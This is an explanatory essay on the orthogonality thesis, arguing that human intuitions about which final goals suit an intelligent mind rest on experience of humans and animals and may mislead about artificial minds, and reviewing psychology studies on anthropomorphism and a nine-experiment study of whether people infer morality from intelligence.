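# Why human intuitions about which goals fit which levels of intelligence may not hold for artificial minds

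## The claim that intuition misjudges what an intelligent machine could want

Philosophers of artificial intelligence disagree about how much a mind's intelligence determines its goals. The question matters to them because many expect machines to outperform humans at nearly every mental task, and what such machines do will depend on their goals as well as their abilities.

A standard example is a machine that is cleverer than any human and has only one goal, to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. Many people feel that this description must contain a mistake. They think anything that clever would see that counting sand is pointless and find something better to do. We can call this feeling that a certain goal and a certain level of intelligence cannot belong to the same mind a "misfit intuition".

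Ordinary experience partly supports the feeling. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung grants that smarter people should, other things equal, also reason better about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. The dispute is over how much we can infer about machines from our experience of humans.

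### Goals and intelligence

On Dung's rough definition, a system's goals are the things that motivate its behaviour or the states it wants to achieve. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. The sand-counting machine might build boats and cameras and study the tides as instrumental goals, while counting sand is its only final goal. Counting sand seems mismatched with intelligence only when it is a final goal, since nobody would find it odd if a geologist counted sand for a salary.

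"Intelligence" has two meanings in this literature. Instrumental intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to whatever ends the agent has. General intelligence is ability across virtually all the tasks humans can think about. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, hold that general intelligence, unlike instrumental intelligence, includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals and revise them. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the legal philosopher John Danaher illustrates the difference with a person who longs to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational, but economists generally see nothing wrong as long as the person has consistent preferences and acts on them.

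Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, many philosophers think it amounts to a theory of how minds work. People also use empathic inference, predicting another mind by imagining themselves in its place. Someone who predicts an intelligent machine's goals by asking what they would do with a superhuman intellect will not come up with counting sand.

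The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name refers to a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on another at right angles to it, where each point stands for a possible agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis more briefly as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. Bostrom means intelligence in the instrumental sense, which is close to economists' notion of rationality with great skill added.

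### Bostrom's warning against anthropomorphism

Before presenting the thesis, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) warns against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in something that is not human. In a space of all possible minds, human minds would form one small, tight cluster. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the British comedian, seem vastly different only because people judge the difference by comparison with other humans. An observer who saw their two brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, down to the same types of neuron and the same neurotransmitters.

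Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can matter a great deal to how a brain works, which weakens the picture somewhat. Arendt and Hill had the same kind of brain anatomically, but that doesn't establish how similar their motives were. There is also no agreed way to measure distance between minds. Still, the argument only requires that people have met a narrow sample of possible minds, which is true on almost any measure.

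People still apply the human scale to machines. They say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate, or that the car didn't want to start. They can overestimate or underestimate the intelligence involved. Observers have credited very simple programs, such as the early chatbot ELIZA, with understanding. They also underrate the intelligence required for seeing and moving, which come so naturally to humans that they seem to need none.

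An alien's motives would be less foreign to us than a machine's. If the alien evolved, Bostrom would not be surprised if it had motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators or offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also show loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. So Bostrom does not hold that minds unlike ours are unpredictable, because a shared kind of origin is a good reason to expect some shared motives.

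An artificial mind need not have that kind of origin, so it need not care about any of these things at all. Bostrom's examples are machines whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximizer became the best known of these. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom devised it to expose flaws in how people think about superintelligence, which they typically picture as an especially clever maths nerd.

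Bostrom claims only that artificial minds need not have human motives. He leaves open how many will lack them, and says that a machine which engineers copied from a human brain might inherit the motives of the original.

Bostrom concedes three kinds of exception to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex motives. A motive may also have to be properly connected to an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's own, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

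*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) traces these exceptions from the 2012 paper to Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, which no longer calls them "weak". The critique argues that the exceptions defeat the thesis as stated, because vast numbers of goals are too complex for vast numbers of minds, and many others undermine themselves. That is fair on a strict reading, though the thesis includes the words "more or less" to allow for exceptions. The exceptions do little to support the intuition that a goal like counting sand doesn't fit an intelligent machine. That goal is simple and takes little memory to store, and a machine pursuing it has every reason to stay intelligent. The critique also accepts that final goals can vary much more than experience of humans and animals would suggest.

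### The calibration argument

Bostrom does not set the reasoning out as premises. Doing so makes it easier to see where someone could resist it:

1. People form misfit intuitions by dealing with humans and animals.
2. Humans and animals share an evolutionary history, and certain goals may accompany certain abilities among them because of that history.
3. An artificial mind can have a different origin, and can lack whatever tied goals to abilities in humans and animals.
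4. A judgement that people formed on one group of cases is poor evidence about cases outside the group, unless there is independent reason to think the same pattern holds there.
5. So, unless there is independent reason to think the pattern holds for artificial minds, misfit intuitions are poor evidence about which goals an intelligent machine could have.

The first premise has some support from psychology. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that anthropomorphism draws on capacities that were useful in the social and ecological settings where human cognition evolved. That would explain why children talk about clouds as if the clouds had intentions. The paper also notes that cultures differ in how readily people attribute minds to nonliving things, so upbringing probably plays a part too. The calibration argument does not depend on which source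 matters more, since neither evolution nor upbringing exposed anyone to superintelligent machines.

The problem is with the third premise. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that everything people usually call intelligence has a single origin, evolution on Earth, and that this biases their view. But the shared origin cannot settle which of two opposite guesses is right. Perhaps intelligence with another cause would have other properties. Or perhaps only evolution, or a close imitation of it, can produce intelligence at all, in which case it might also produce the familiar motives.

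Critics can also try to supply the independent reason that the fourth premise requires. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers one based on the limits of computation. An agent in the real world faces far more possible sequences of action than any computer could examine. Heylighen argues that values pick out the few worth considering, so an agent with one rigid goal and no other values would have too many options to search. If this is right, the misfit is real for machines as well as animals, and the case for it doesn't depend on intuition. The obvious reply is that the values that narrow the search could be instrumental, since a machine can learn that tides affect a sand count without caring about tides for their own sake.

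### Losing a reason for "impossible"

If the calibration argument succeeds, it removes one reason for thinking that a superintelligent sand-counter is impossible, but it does not show that one is possible.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online reference work Arbital that defends Bostrom's claim, classes the sense that AIs "will" want some particular things as "an undermined intuition". It also considers an argument from the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 such descriptions, and the statement "some mind has this property" has that many chances to be true. But the same reasoning applies to any property, so some of those minds presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptic will expect those minds to be feeble or defective in other ways, and may expect the same of minds that want only paperclips. The article accepts that,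 for someone not already convinced, the argument from numbers supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

Bostrom's presentation has a related weakness. In 2012 he wrote that one can "easily conceive" of the sand-counting machine, but conceiving of a mind also relies on intuition, shaped by the same narrow experience. Anyone who distrusts the feeling that the machine is impossible should be about as wary of the feeling that it is possible. In a 2014 version reposted by the website Afflictor, Bostrom wrote instead that there is "nothing paradoxical" about such a machine. That is a claim about logic, which people can test by argument without relying on intuitions about minds.

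The case that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal therefore needs other arguments. Stuart Armstrong, for instance, described designs for agents with almost any goal. Others defend strong orthogonality, the further claim that creating an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal itself.

### How much the feeling should count

A little probability theory makes the disagreement more exact. How far a misfit feeling should move someone depends on how often the feeling arises for impossible pairings compared with possible ones. In symbols:

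$$\frac{P(\text{impossible}\mid\text{feeling})}{P(\text{possible}\mid\text{feeling})}=\frac{P(\text{impossible})}{P(\text{possible})}\times\frac{P(\text{feeling}\mid\text{impossible})}{P(\text{feeling}\mid\text{possible})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured it, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose first that a strange goal in a clever machine produces the feeling with probability 0.9 whether or not the pairing is possible. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the feeling should not change anyone's estimate. A person who began by giving impossibility a 20% chance should stay at 20%, however vivid the feeling is.

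Now suppose that the feeling arises with probability 0.9 for impossible pairings and 0.45 for possible ones. The ratio is 2, so the feeling doubles the odds of impossibility. The same person goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 2, or from 20% to about 33%, which is a real change but well short of proof. On these numbers, the absence of the feeling would be stronger evidence than its presence. It has probability 0.1 for impossible pairings and 0.55 for possible ones, so it would lower the probability of impossibility from 20% to about 4%.

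If one person's feeling doubles the odds that a claim is true, a hundred people reporting the same feeling should not double them a hundred times. Their reports are not independent, because the people belong to one species and have dealt with the same sorts of minds.

Much of the dispute is about which of the two descriptions is right. The calibration argument supports the first. On this argument, the feeling responds to how far a goal is from human goals, and that distance has no known connection to whether an intelligent mind could have the goal. Müller and Cannon, or Heylighen, would have grounds for something closer to the second. Each describes a link between intelligence and goals that could hold for any mind, and a feeling that people acquired from humans might still reflect such a link. Checking directly would require non-human pairings of intelligence and goals already known to be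 possible or impossible, and there are few of these.

### Three things "does not fit" can mean

The ratio also depends on what "possible" means. The anarchist writer William Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, objects that a mind can be possible without being stable or at all probable. Someone who says that a goal does not fit an intelligent machine may mean that the combination is incoherent, that it is unstable, or that nobody is likely to build such a machine.

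An incoherent pairing is one whose description contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does. Whether an intelligent sand-counter is incoherent depends largely on how intelligence is defined. There is no contradiction if intelligence is skill at finding means, but there is one if it includes good judgement about ends. Heylighen cites several critics who hold that maximizing paperclips can hardly be a sign of intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Arbital's answer is that a machine capable of enclosing a star in solar collectors would be just as capable if people declined to call it intelligent.

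An unstable pairing of intelligence and goal can exist but will not last. Bostrom's mind that longs to be stupid is one example. Müller and Cannon suggest a wider class. A human brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it, and they ask what would prevent a generally superintelligent machine from doing the same. The misfit intuition, as people usually voice it, is about this kind of instability. Someone who says "It would see that this is pointless" is predicting that the machine will change its mind, which presupposes that a machine with the goal could exist for at least a while.

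Bostrom's thesis does not address how likely any combination of intelligence and goals is. In another footnote, Bostrom says that logical possibility does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise use the thesis to answer the intuition that boring goals would be stupid, and say that it does not settle how hard any goal is to instil. Readers still confuse possibility with likelihood, perhaps because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* reports a poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical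 possibility. The samples are tiny, but the difference suggests that the term did not convey the thesis clearly.

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel grants that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but thinks this is unlikely in practice. Part of the evidence is that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend their compassion further still. But people formed their intuitions by observing these same creatures, so the comparison adds little about machines. Goertzel's better argument is that developers won't pick a mind at random from all possible minds. They will start from some version of human values and build systems to serve at least some humans. Whether that is enough to keep out strange goals depends on how well their methods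 work, and the systems they build can provide evidence on that.

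## The alien on the magazine cover: how people predict other minds

Pulp science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien on the cover, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used these covers to explain how people misjudge minds unlike their own. The alien resembles a giant insect and evolved separately from humans, so it has no more reason to desire a woman than a man has to desire a giant insect.

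Yudkowsky doubts that the artists ever reasoned that all minds work alike. They probably never asked what the alien found attractive. If they had spelled out their thinking, it might have run like this:

1. The woman looks attractive to me.
2. So she is attractive, just as she is tall.
3. Anyone who sees her will notice that she is attractive.
4. So the alien wants her.

The mistake is in step 2. The woman's height is a fact about her alone, but whether she is attractive depends on who is looking. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggests that people store attractiveness the same way as height or weight, so it feels like a property of the woman. The name comes from the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes, who complained that people treat probabilities as features of objects when they are features of what somebody knows.

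Yudkowsky and Soares give a slightly different diagnosis in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the supplement to their book. In their account, the artists did think about the alien's mind, but they imagined looking through its eyes with their own tastes, so the scene didn't strike them as absurd, as an alien lusting after a pine tree or some pasta would have. Both diagnoses are guesses. Publishers also chose covers to sell magazines, and an artist could paint the scene without finding it plausible. The covers therefore illustrate a mistake but are poor evidence of how often people make it.

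The same mistake could produce a misfit intuition. Someone who finds counting sand pointless may assume that the pointlessness is a property of the counting, which any intelligent observer would detect. The comparison with the alien is imperfect, though, because many philosophers think some goals are worthless whatever anyone feels about them, while hardly anyone thinks women are attractive independently of who is looking. If those philosophers are right, an intelligent machine might notice that such a goal is worthless.

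Yudkowsky also imagines how the illustrator would answer the objection that a giant male bug would prefer giant female bugs. The illustrator says the alien might at first, but will soon notice that human skin is softer than an exoskeleton and re-engineer itself to like soft skin. This repeats the mistake, because an alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want different tastes unless it has a human sense of which tastes are better to have. The prediction that an intelligent sand-counter "would see that this is pointless" and change its goal may likewise assume, without saying so, that the sand-counter has a human sense of which goals are better to have.

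Yudkowsky adds that if people got a belief by consulting their own minds, rationalizing it later doesn't change where it came from. That is true, but independent reasons can still support a belief with a bad origin, and the calibration argument allows for such reasons.

### Simulation and theory

Yudkowsky attributes the error to humans having evolved to model other humans. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human they had to compete or cooperate with. They dealt with animals too, but as Yudkowsky points out in *Humans in Funny Suits*, they could tame or net an animal without modelling its mind in detail.

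He supports this with a genetic argument that human minds must be built alike. Suppose a mental ability depends on ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Then only one person in 1,024 (2^10) has all ten and so has the ability. Natural selection can therefore build complicated machinery only from genes that nearly everybody already has. This is a reason to expect the same basic parts in every human brain, though people with the same parts can still want quite different things.

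People can predict what someone else will do by using their own mind as a model of the other person's, which Yudkowsky calls empathic inference. This works among humans because their minds have the same parts, and it doesn't require knowing how brains work. Suppose you want to know what a colleague will do after missing the last bus home. You imagine being at the stop with the colleague's beliefs and mood, as far as you know them, and consider what you would do. If you would take a taxi, you predict that the colleague will too, or, if you remember that they are short of money, that they will walk.

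Philosophers call this account simulation theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), it holds that we don't need to store general information about what makes people tick, since "we just do the ticking for them". We do have to adjust for evident differences between ourselves and the other person, such as differences in skill. But we adjust only for the differences we notice, and the cover artist noticed that the alien had a different body.

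The rival account is that people apply a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* traces this idea to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that we understand mental life through a "folk" theory and not by direct access to our inner lives. On this account, you predict the taxi because you know, perhaps without having put it into words, that people who want to get home and believe the buses have stopped will look for another way. You don't need to consider how you would react to missing a bus. There are also mixed accounts, and *the rise of simulation theory*, a post on a philosophy blog, attributes one to Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich.

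The two accounts give different reasons why people have trouble with the sand-counter. If people predict other minds by simulation, the simulation never produces a wish to count sand, because they can't find that wish in themselves. If they use a theory, they can learn a generalization about a motive they have never felt. But they would have learned or inherited that theory from life among humans, and it could easily contain a rule such as "clever people get bored with trivial tasks". On either account, predictions about a mind with a different design are unreliable, though not always wrong.

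### Triangles with motives

People need very little prompting to see a mind. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard cutouts slightly between exposures.

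They asked a first group of 34 female students to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen of the students told a connected story. In one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

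Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people, and then asked the viewers questions. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

Heider and Simmel had arranged the shapes to chase, hit and hide from each other, and used words like "fight" in their own summary of the scenes, so the film does not show that people see minds in just any movement. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that much of the later research has also relied on the same short film. The kind of motive the students supplied is what matters for strange goals. They had no information about what a triangle might want, and they filled the gap with jealousy, fear, bullying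 and love.

People don't do this equally for everything or at all times. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors that determine when they will:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply.
- **Effectance motivation.** They do it more when they want to explain and predict what something will do.
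- **Sociality motivation.** They do it more when they want company.

Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to anthropomorphize something when they want to predict it. Harris (2020) writes that they do this more with things that don't function as intended, because blaming a mind gives them a way to predict what will happen next. This could explain why people say a car "didn't want to start".

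This theory seems to predict that people would anthropomorphize a superintelligent machine a lot, because they would badly want to know what it was going to do and few of them know much about any nonhuman intelligence they could use as a model. That is an inference from the theory, which Epley and colleagues devised to explain how people treat gods, pets, gadgets and computers. The theory also implies that people who know more about how a particular machine works should rely less on their knowledge of humans.

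### Working back from actions to goals

Heider and Simmel's students had to work backwards from movements to motives. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave a mathematical account of how people might do this. Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would have made someone plan them. For a given environment, Bayes' rule gives

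$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal})$$

The term P(actions | goal) is high when the actions are an efficient way to reach the goal. The model allows for some inefficiency, and one setting controls how often the agent takes a poor step. The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal seemed before anyone saw the agent act.

Baker and colleagues tested the model with animated dots in simple mazes. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, and asked which place was its goal. In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap. If the dot went around the wall anyway, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached faster through the gap. They did not draw this conclusion from the same detour when the wall had no gap.

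The best version of the model in each experiment matched the judgements closely, with correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 in three experiments with 16, 16 and 23 participants. A simpler rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well in the first experiment, at 0.96. Its worst result was 0.54 in the third, where participants had to predict a new route from earlier ones. The best version of the model allowed agents to change their goals in two experiments, and to have subgoals on the way in the other.

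People may not carry out the whole calculation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) lists later work in which inverse planning predicted human judgements about emotions, groups and agents who make mistakes. But *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability* (2018) objects that nobody could consider every possible plan in a complex situation, and proposes that people consider a few plans that they find easy to predict. If so, people may never weigh a strange goal against the alternatives, because it doesn't occur to them.

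A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the prior matters. You watch someone count grains of sand for an hour. Suppose that this would happen with probability 0.9 if counting sand were the person's final goal, and with probability 0.001 otherwise. Suppose also that before you saw any counting, you gave the goal a probability of 0.001. Then

$$P(\text{final goal}\mid\text{counting})=\frac{0.9\times0.001}{0.9\times0.001+0.001\times0.999}\approx0.47$$

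The hour of counting is 900 times more probable if the person has the goal than if not, but you should still think it slightly more likely that something else explains it, such as a salary or a bet. If you had initially given the goal a probability of 0.5, the same hour would raise it to about 0.999. If you had started at one in a million, it would rise only to about 0.0009. And if you had started at zero, because you thought the goal impossible for such a mind, no amount of counting would change your estimate.

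Watching for longer may not settle the matter either. A second hour of counting would be strong new evidence only if people who count for other reasons tended to stop after the first, and someone paid to count probably wouldn't.

Experience of humans shapes the prior. A low prior is sensible for a person on a beach, because almost none of the many people you have met or heard of counted sand for its own sake. You can infer little about a machine from those people, but nothing supports a prior of 0.5 for it either. A sensible prior would have to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how engineers built and trained the machine.

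The other half of the calculation, the expectation that agents pursue their goals efficiently, may transfer better to machines. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants under a year old expected even moving shapes to take efficient routes to their goals. An intelligent machine should also take efficient routes, whatever its goal. So people could be quite good at seeing that a machine's actions serve some goal and still be bad at guessing which goals are likely.

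The maze experiments don't test this last point. The experimenters marked the places where the dots might be going, so participants didn't have to imagine alien goals, though calling the dots aliens might have invited them to. Baker and colleagues say that an infinite number of goals could explain any behaviour, so an observer needs strong prior knowledge to infer one. They leave open whether people infer goals from a theory or by running their own planning in reverse. Their model fits both, although Saxe had earlier argued against the second explanation, known as simulation.

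### What animals add

People may see a simple goal as a sign of stupidity, rather than just an unusual taste, because of the animals they know. Spiders spin webs and ticks wait for hosts, and neither does much of what people would call thinking. Familiar animals with few drives usually have limited mental abilities, while humans, the most intelligent, want many different things. Someone used to this pattern would imagine a mind like a tick's when told that a machine wants only to count sand.

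Parts of this story have support. Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, argues that people use the same unconscious folk psychology to interpret animal and human behaviour, so it is reasonable to think that they have the same expectations of both. People also tend to think dogs and frogs have feelings but little capacity for thought. However, it is conjecture that people learn from animals to link simple goals with low intelligence, and then apply that link to machines. One could test this by describing unfamiliar creatures that differ only in how many things they want, and asking people how intelligent each one is.

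The pattern is also less consistent than the spider and the tick suggest. A rat is not very clever, but it has several drives because it has to eat, mate, keep warm and avoid cats. And people know of brilliant chess players who seem to care about little except chess, though even these players still have basic drives such as hunger.

The association could come from machines themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "mechanomorphism" for the habit of expecting any machine to behave like a stereotypical "mere machine". Someone with this habit pictures the sand-counter as a runaway lawnmower, repeating its task because it is too stupid to notice anything else. They trace the habit to a sharp division in the brain between animals and everything else. Some patients with brain damage can no longer recognize animals by sight but still recognize other things, and some have the opposite problem.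 This is good evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of recognition separately, but much weaker evidence about where people get their expectations of what a machine could want.

### Correcting for the difference

People can revise their first impressions. Heider and Simmel's students presumably did not go on believing that a cardboard triangle was a bully. Someone who knows that a machine is not human could likewise notice the intuition that its goal does not fit its intelligence, remember where such intuitions come from, and set it aside.

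A 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil suggests that people find it hard to imagine a mind without human limits. As Yudkowsky reports it, participants firmly said that God could be in more than one place at once and attend to many events at the same time. They then read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. When they answered questions about the stories or retold them, they treated God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group read the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same kind of mistake, though significantly less than the first group.

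Telling people not to see minds in moving shapes does not seem to stop them either. Baker and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs in which adults received this instruction but still had a strong sense of minds at work when they watched films of the shapes.

But Barrett and Keil's participants answered correctly when asked directly. They made mistakes when they were busy following a story, and stories encourage readers to think about one event at a time, whoever the character is. A philosopher who spends a week considering whether a superintelligence could want to count sand is in a better position than someone retelling a story from memory. The study is more worrying for people who reason about machines by imagining scenarios, because the longer the scenario, the more chances they have to return to their old assumptions.

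In the film *The Matrix*, for example, the artificial intelligence Agent Smith is at first cool and unemotional, as if the writers had deliberately left out human feelings. Later he tells a human prisoner how much humanity disgusts him, and his face shows it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that disgust at human emotion is itself an emotional reaction, and that nothing about being a machine would produce it.

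People can also overcorrect by assuming that machines must lack every human trait. Dacey warns that anthropomorphizing animals probably leads to errors in many cases, but that nobody can know which cases without testing, and the same applies to machines. Yudkowsky thinks people can't stop anthropomorphizing by an act of will but can get better with practice. He recommends studying evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, because natural selection designs complicated things without having a mind, and people who try to predict it by asking what they would do in its place can find out that they were wrong.

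## Nine experiments on whether people infer morality from intelligence

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments on whether people expect better motives from a more intelligent agent. The experiments varied the agent's intelligence and kept the rest of its description the same. The paper reports 3,895 participants in the United Kingdom, although the separate samples add up to 3,913. Myers and Everett say they preregistered all nine experiments, meaning they filed their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data, but their supplementary materials are inconsistent about one study.

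Participants read a short description of an agent and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous it was, among other qualities, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). In the four pilot studies, the agent was always an AI. In the five main studies, some participants read about a fictional system called OmegaAI and others about a man called Tom.

### Describing a cleverer agent

In Pilot A, one group read that experts expected AI to overtake human intelligence soon, and another read that it would not come close for the foreseeable future. The first group gave the morality of future AI an average rating of 3.20, compared with 2.57 in the second. The difference was about half the typical spread of individual ratings (Cohen's d = 0.48). Pilot B described OmegaAI either as making a breakthrough in vaccine research or as talking nonsense about vaccines, and the effect was larger (d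 = 0.63). But a vaccine breakthrough is a good deed as well as a sign of intelligence, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

Pilots C and D used a before-and-after design. Participants rated OmegaAI, read that a discovery in machine learning had made it superintelligent, and rated it again. Despite this large leap in ability, its morality rating rose only slightly, from 3.22 to 3.46 in Pilot C, which presented it as similar to ChatGPT, and from 2.68 to 3.12 in Pilot D, which presented it as an early autonomous agent.

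Study 1a went back to separate groups and introduced Tom. Participants read that experts had run many tests on OmegaAI or Tom and found "extremely high" or "very low" intelligence. Study 1b repeated the before-and-after design. A machine-learning breakthrough raised OmegaAI's intelligence, and a pill took Tom from very low to superhuman intelligence. In both studies, participants rated both OmegaAI and Tom as more moral when they were more intelligent.

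However, participants did not think a superintelligent machine would be especially good. OmegaAI scored only 3.54 out of 7 for morality after its upgrade in Study 1b. In the pilots and Studies 1a and 1b, participants judged even the most intelligent version of the AI to be less moral than an average person. They mainly seem to have thought that an unintelligent machine has hardly any morality.

Participants also had little trouble with the idea of an intelligent but immoral machine. In Study 1a, some participants read about an agent's morality but not its intelligence. Those told that OmegaAI was very low in morality still rated its intelligence at 4.69 and thought it more intelligent than the average person. The rating for an immoral Tom was 3.81. The experiments therefore found a rule of thumb about which qualities tend to go together, which is weaker than an intuition that some goals don't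 fit some levels of intelligence. The vignettes also didn't mention trivial goals, such as counting sand, which might produce a stronger reaction.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

"Moral" can describe a person's competence or their motivation. Moral competence is knowing what is right, which means understanding moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out well or badly, and explaining why. Moral motivation is caring about what is right. A good con artist, for example, knows what will hurt a victim and does it anyway.

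Competence consists largely of knowledge and prediction, so it is reasonable to expect it to grow with intelligence. The dispute about goals has more to do with motivation. Dung argues that a superintelligent system would usually keep bad final goals whatever its capacity for moral judgement, though some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

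Studies 2a and 2b therefore measured the two separately, with three questions for each. To measure motivation, Myers and Everett asked how concerned the agent was with avoiding harm, how motivated it was to help others, and how fair it was. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, which is very close to instrumental intelligence.

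Participants inferred both competence and motivation from the AI's intelligence, but competence more strongly. In Study 2a, they rated the AI's competence at 2.08 when its intelligence was low and 4.01 when it was high (d = 1.55), and its motivation at 2.77 and 4.03 (d = 0.89). In Study 2b, the upgrade raised its competence rating from 2.22 to 4.73 and its motivation rating from 2.76 to 4.51. After the upgrade, participants thought OmegaAI was slightly better motivated than the average person.

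In Study 3, participants read about the same upgrade and rated directly how it had affected each quality, using a slider from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase). The average ratings were 19 for the AI's competence and 14 for its motivation, compared with 19 and 12 for Tom. People therefore endorse the inference when they can see what they are being asked, although asking how much something changed may encourage them to think that it did.

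Some of the rise in "motivation" could be a rise in competence. Myers and Everett measured motivation by averaging three answers, and the fairness question asked partly about being unbiased and impartial. Someone could consider a machine impartial because it has no friends to favour, without supposing that it cares about anyone.

### Trust and danger

The table shows the change in the average rating when the agent was more intelligent, with Cohen's d in brackets. For Studies 2a and 2b, the morality column shows moral motivation. In the before-and-after studies (C, D, 1b and 2b), d is the average change relative to the spread of individual changes, so points on the scale are a safer way to compare those studies with the others.

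| Study | Agent | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | AI | +0.63 (0.48) | +0.54 (0.40) | +1.03 (0.70) |
| Pilot B | AI | +0.93 (0.63) | +1.53 (1.13) | −0.32 (0.22) |
| Pilot C | AI | +0.24 (0.22) | −0.18 (0.16) | +0.83 (0.80) |
| Pilot D | AI | +0.44 (0.38) | +0.42 (0.37) | +0.89 (0.68) |
| 1a | AI | +0.94 (0.76) | +1.59 (1.16) | +0.01 (0.00) |
| 1a | Human | +0.60 (0.64) | +0.67 (0.62) | +0.22 (0.17) |
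| 1b | AI | +1.11 (0.78) | +1.80 (1.02) | +0.02 (0.01) |
| 1b | Human | +0.23 (0.17) | +0.24 (0.15) | +0.64 (0.47) |
| 2a | AI | +1.26 (0.89) | +1.97 (1.32) | −0.11 (0.08) |
| 2a | Human | +0.86 (0.88) | +0.57 (0.51) | +0.45 (0.34) |
| 2b | AI | +1.75 (1.07) | +2.04 (1.05) | −0.37 (0.17) |
| 2b | Human | +0.84 (0.56) | +0.19 (0.12) | +0.54 (0.29) |

Higher intelligence increased trust in the AI in every study except Pilot C, where trust fell slightly, although Myers and Everett write that it rose in all of them. Trust often rose more than perceived morality did. Some of the added trust may have nothing to do with morals, because people also call a machine trustworthy when it gives correct answers.

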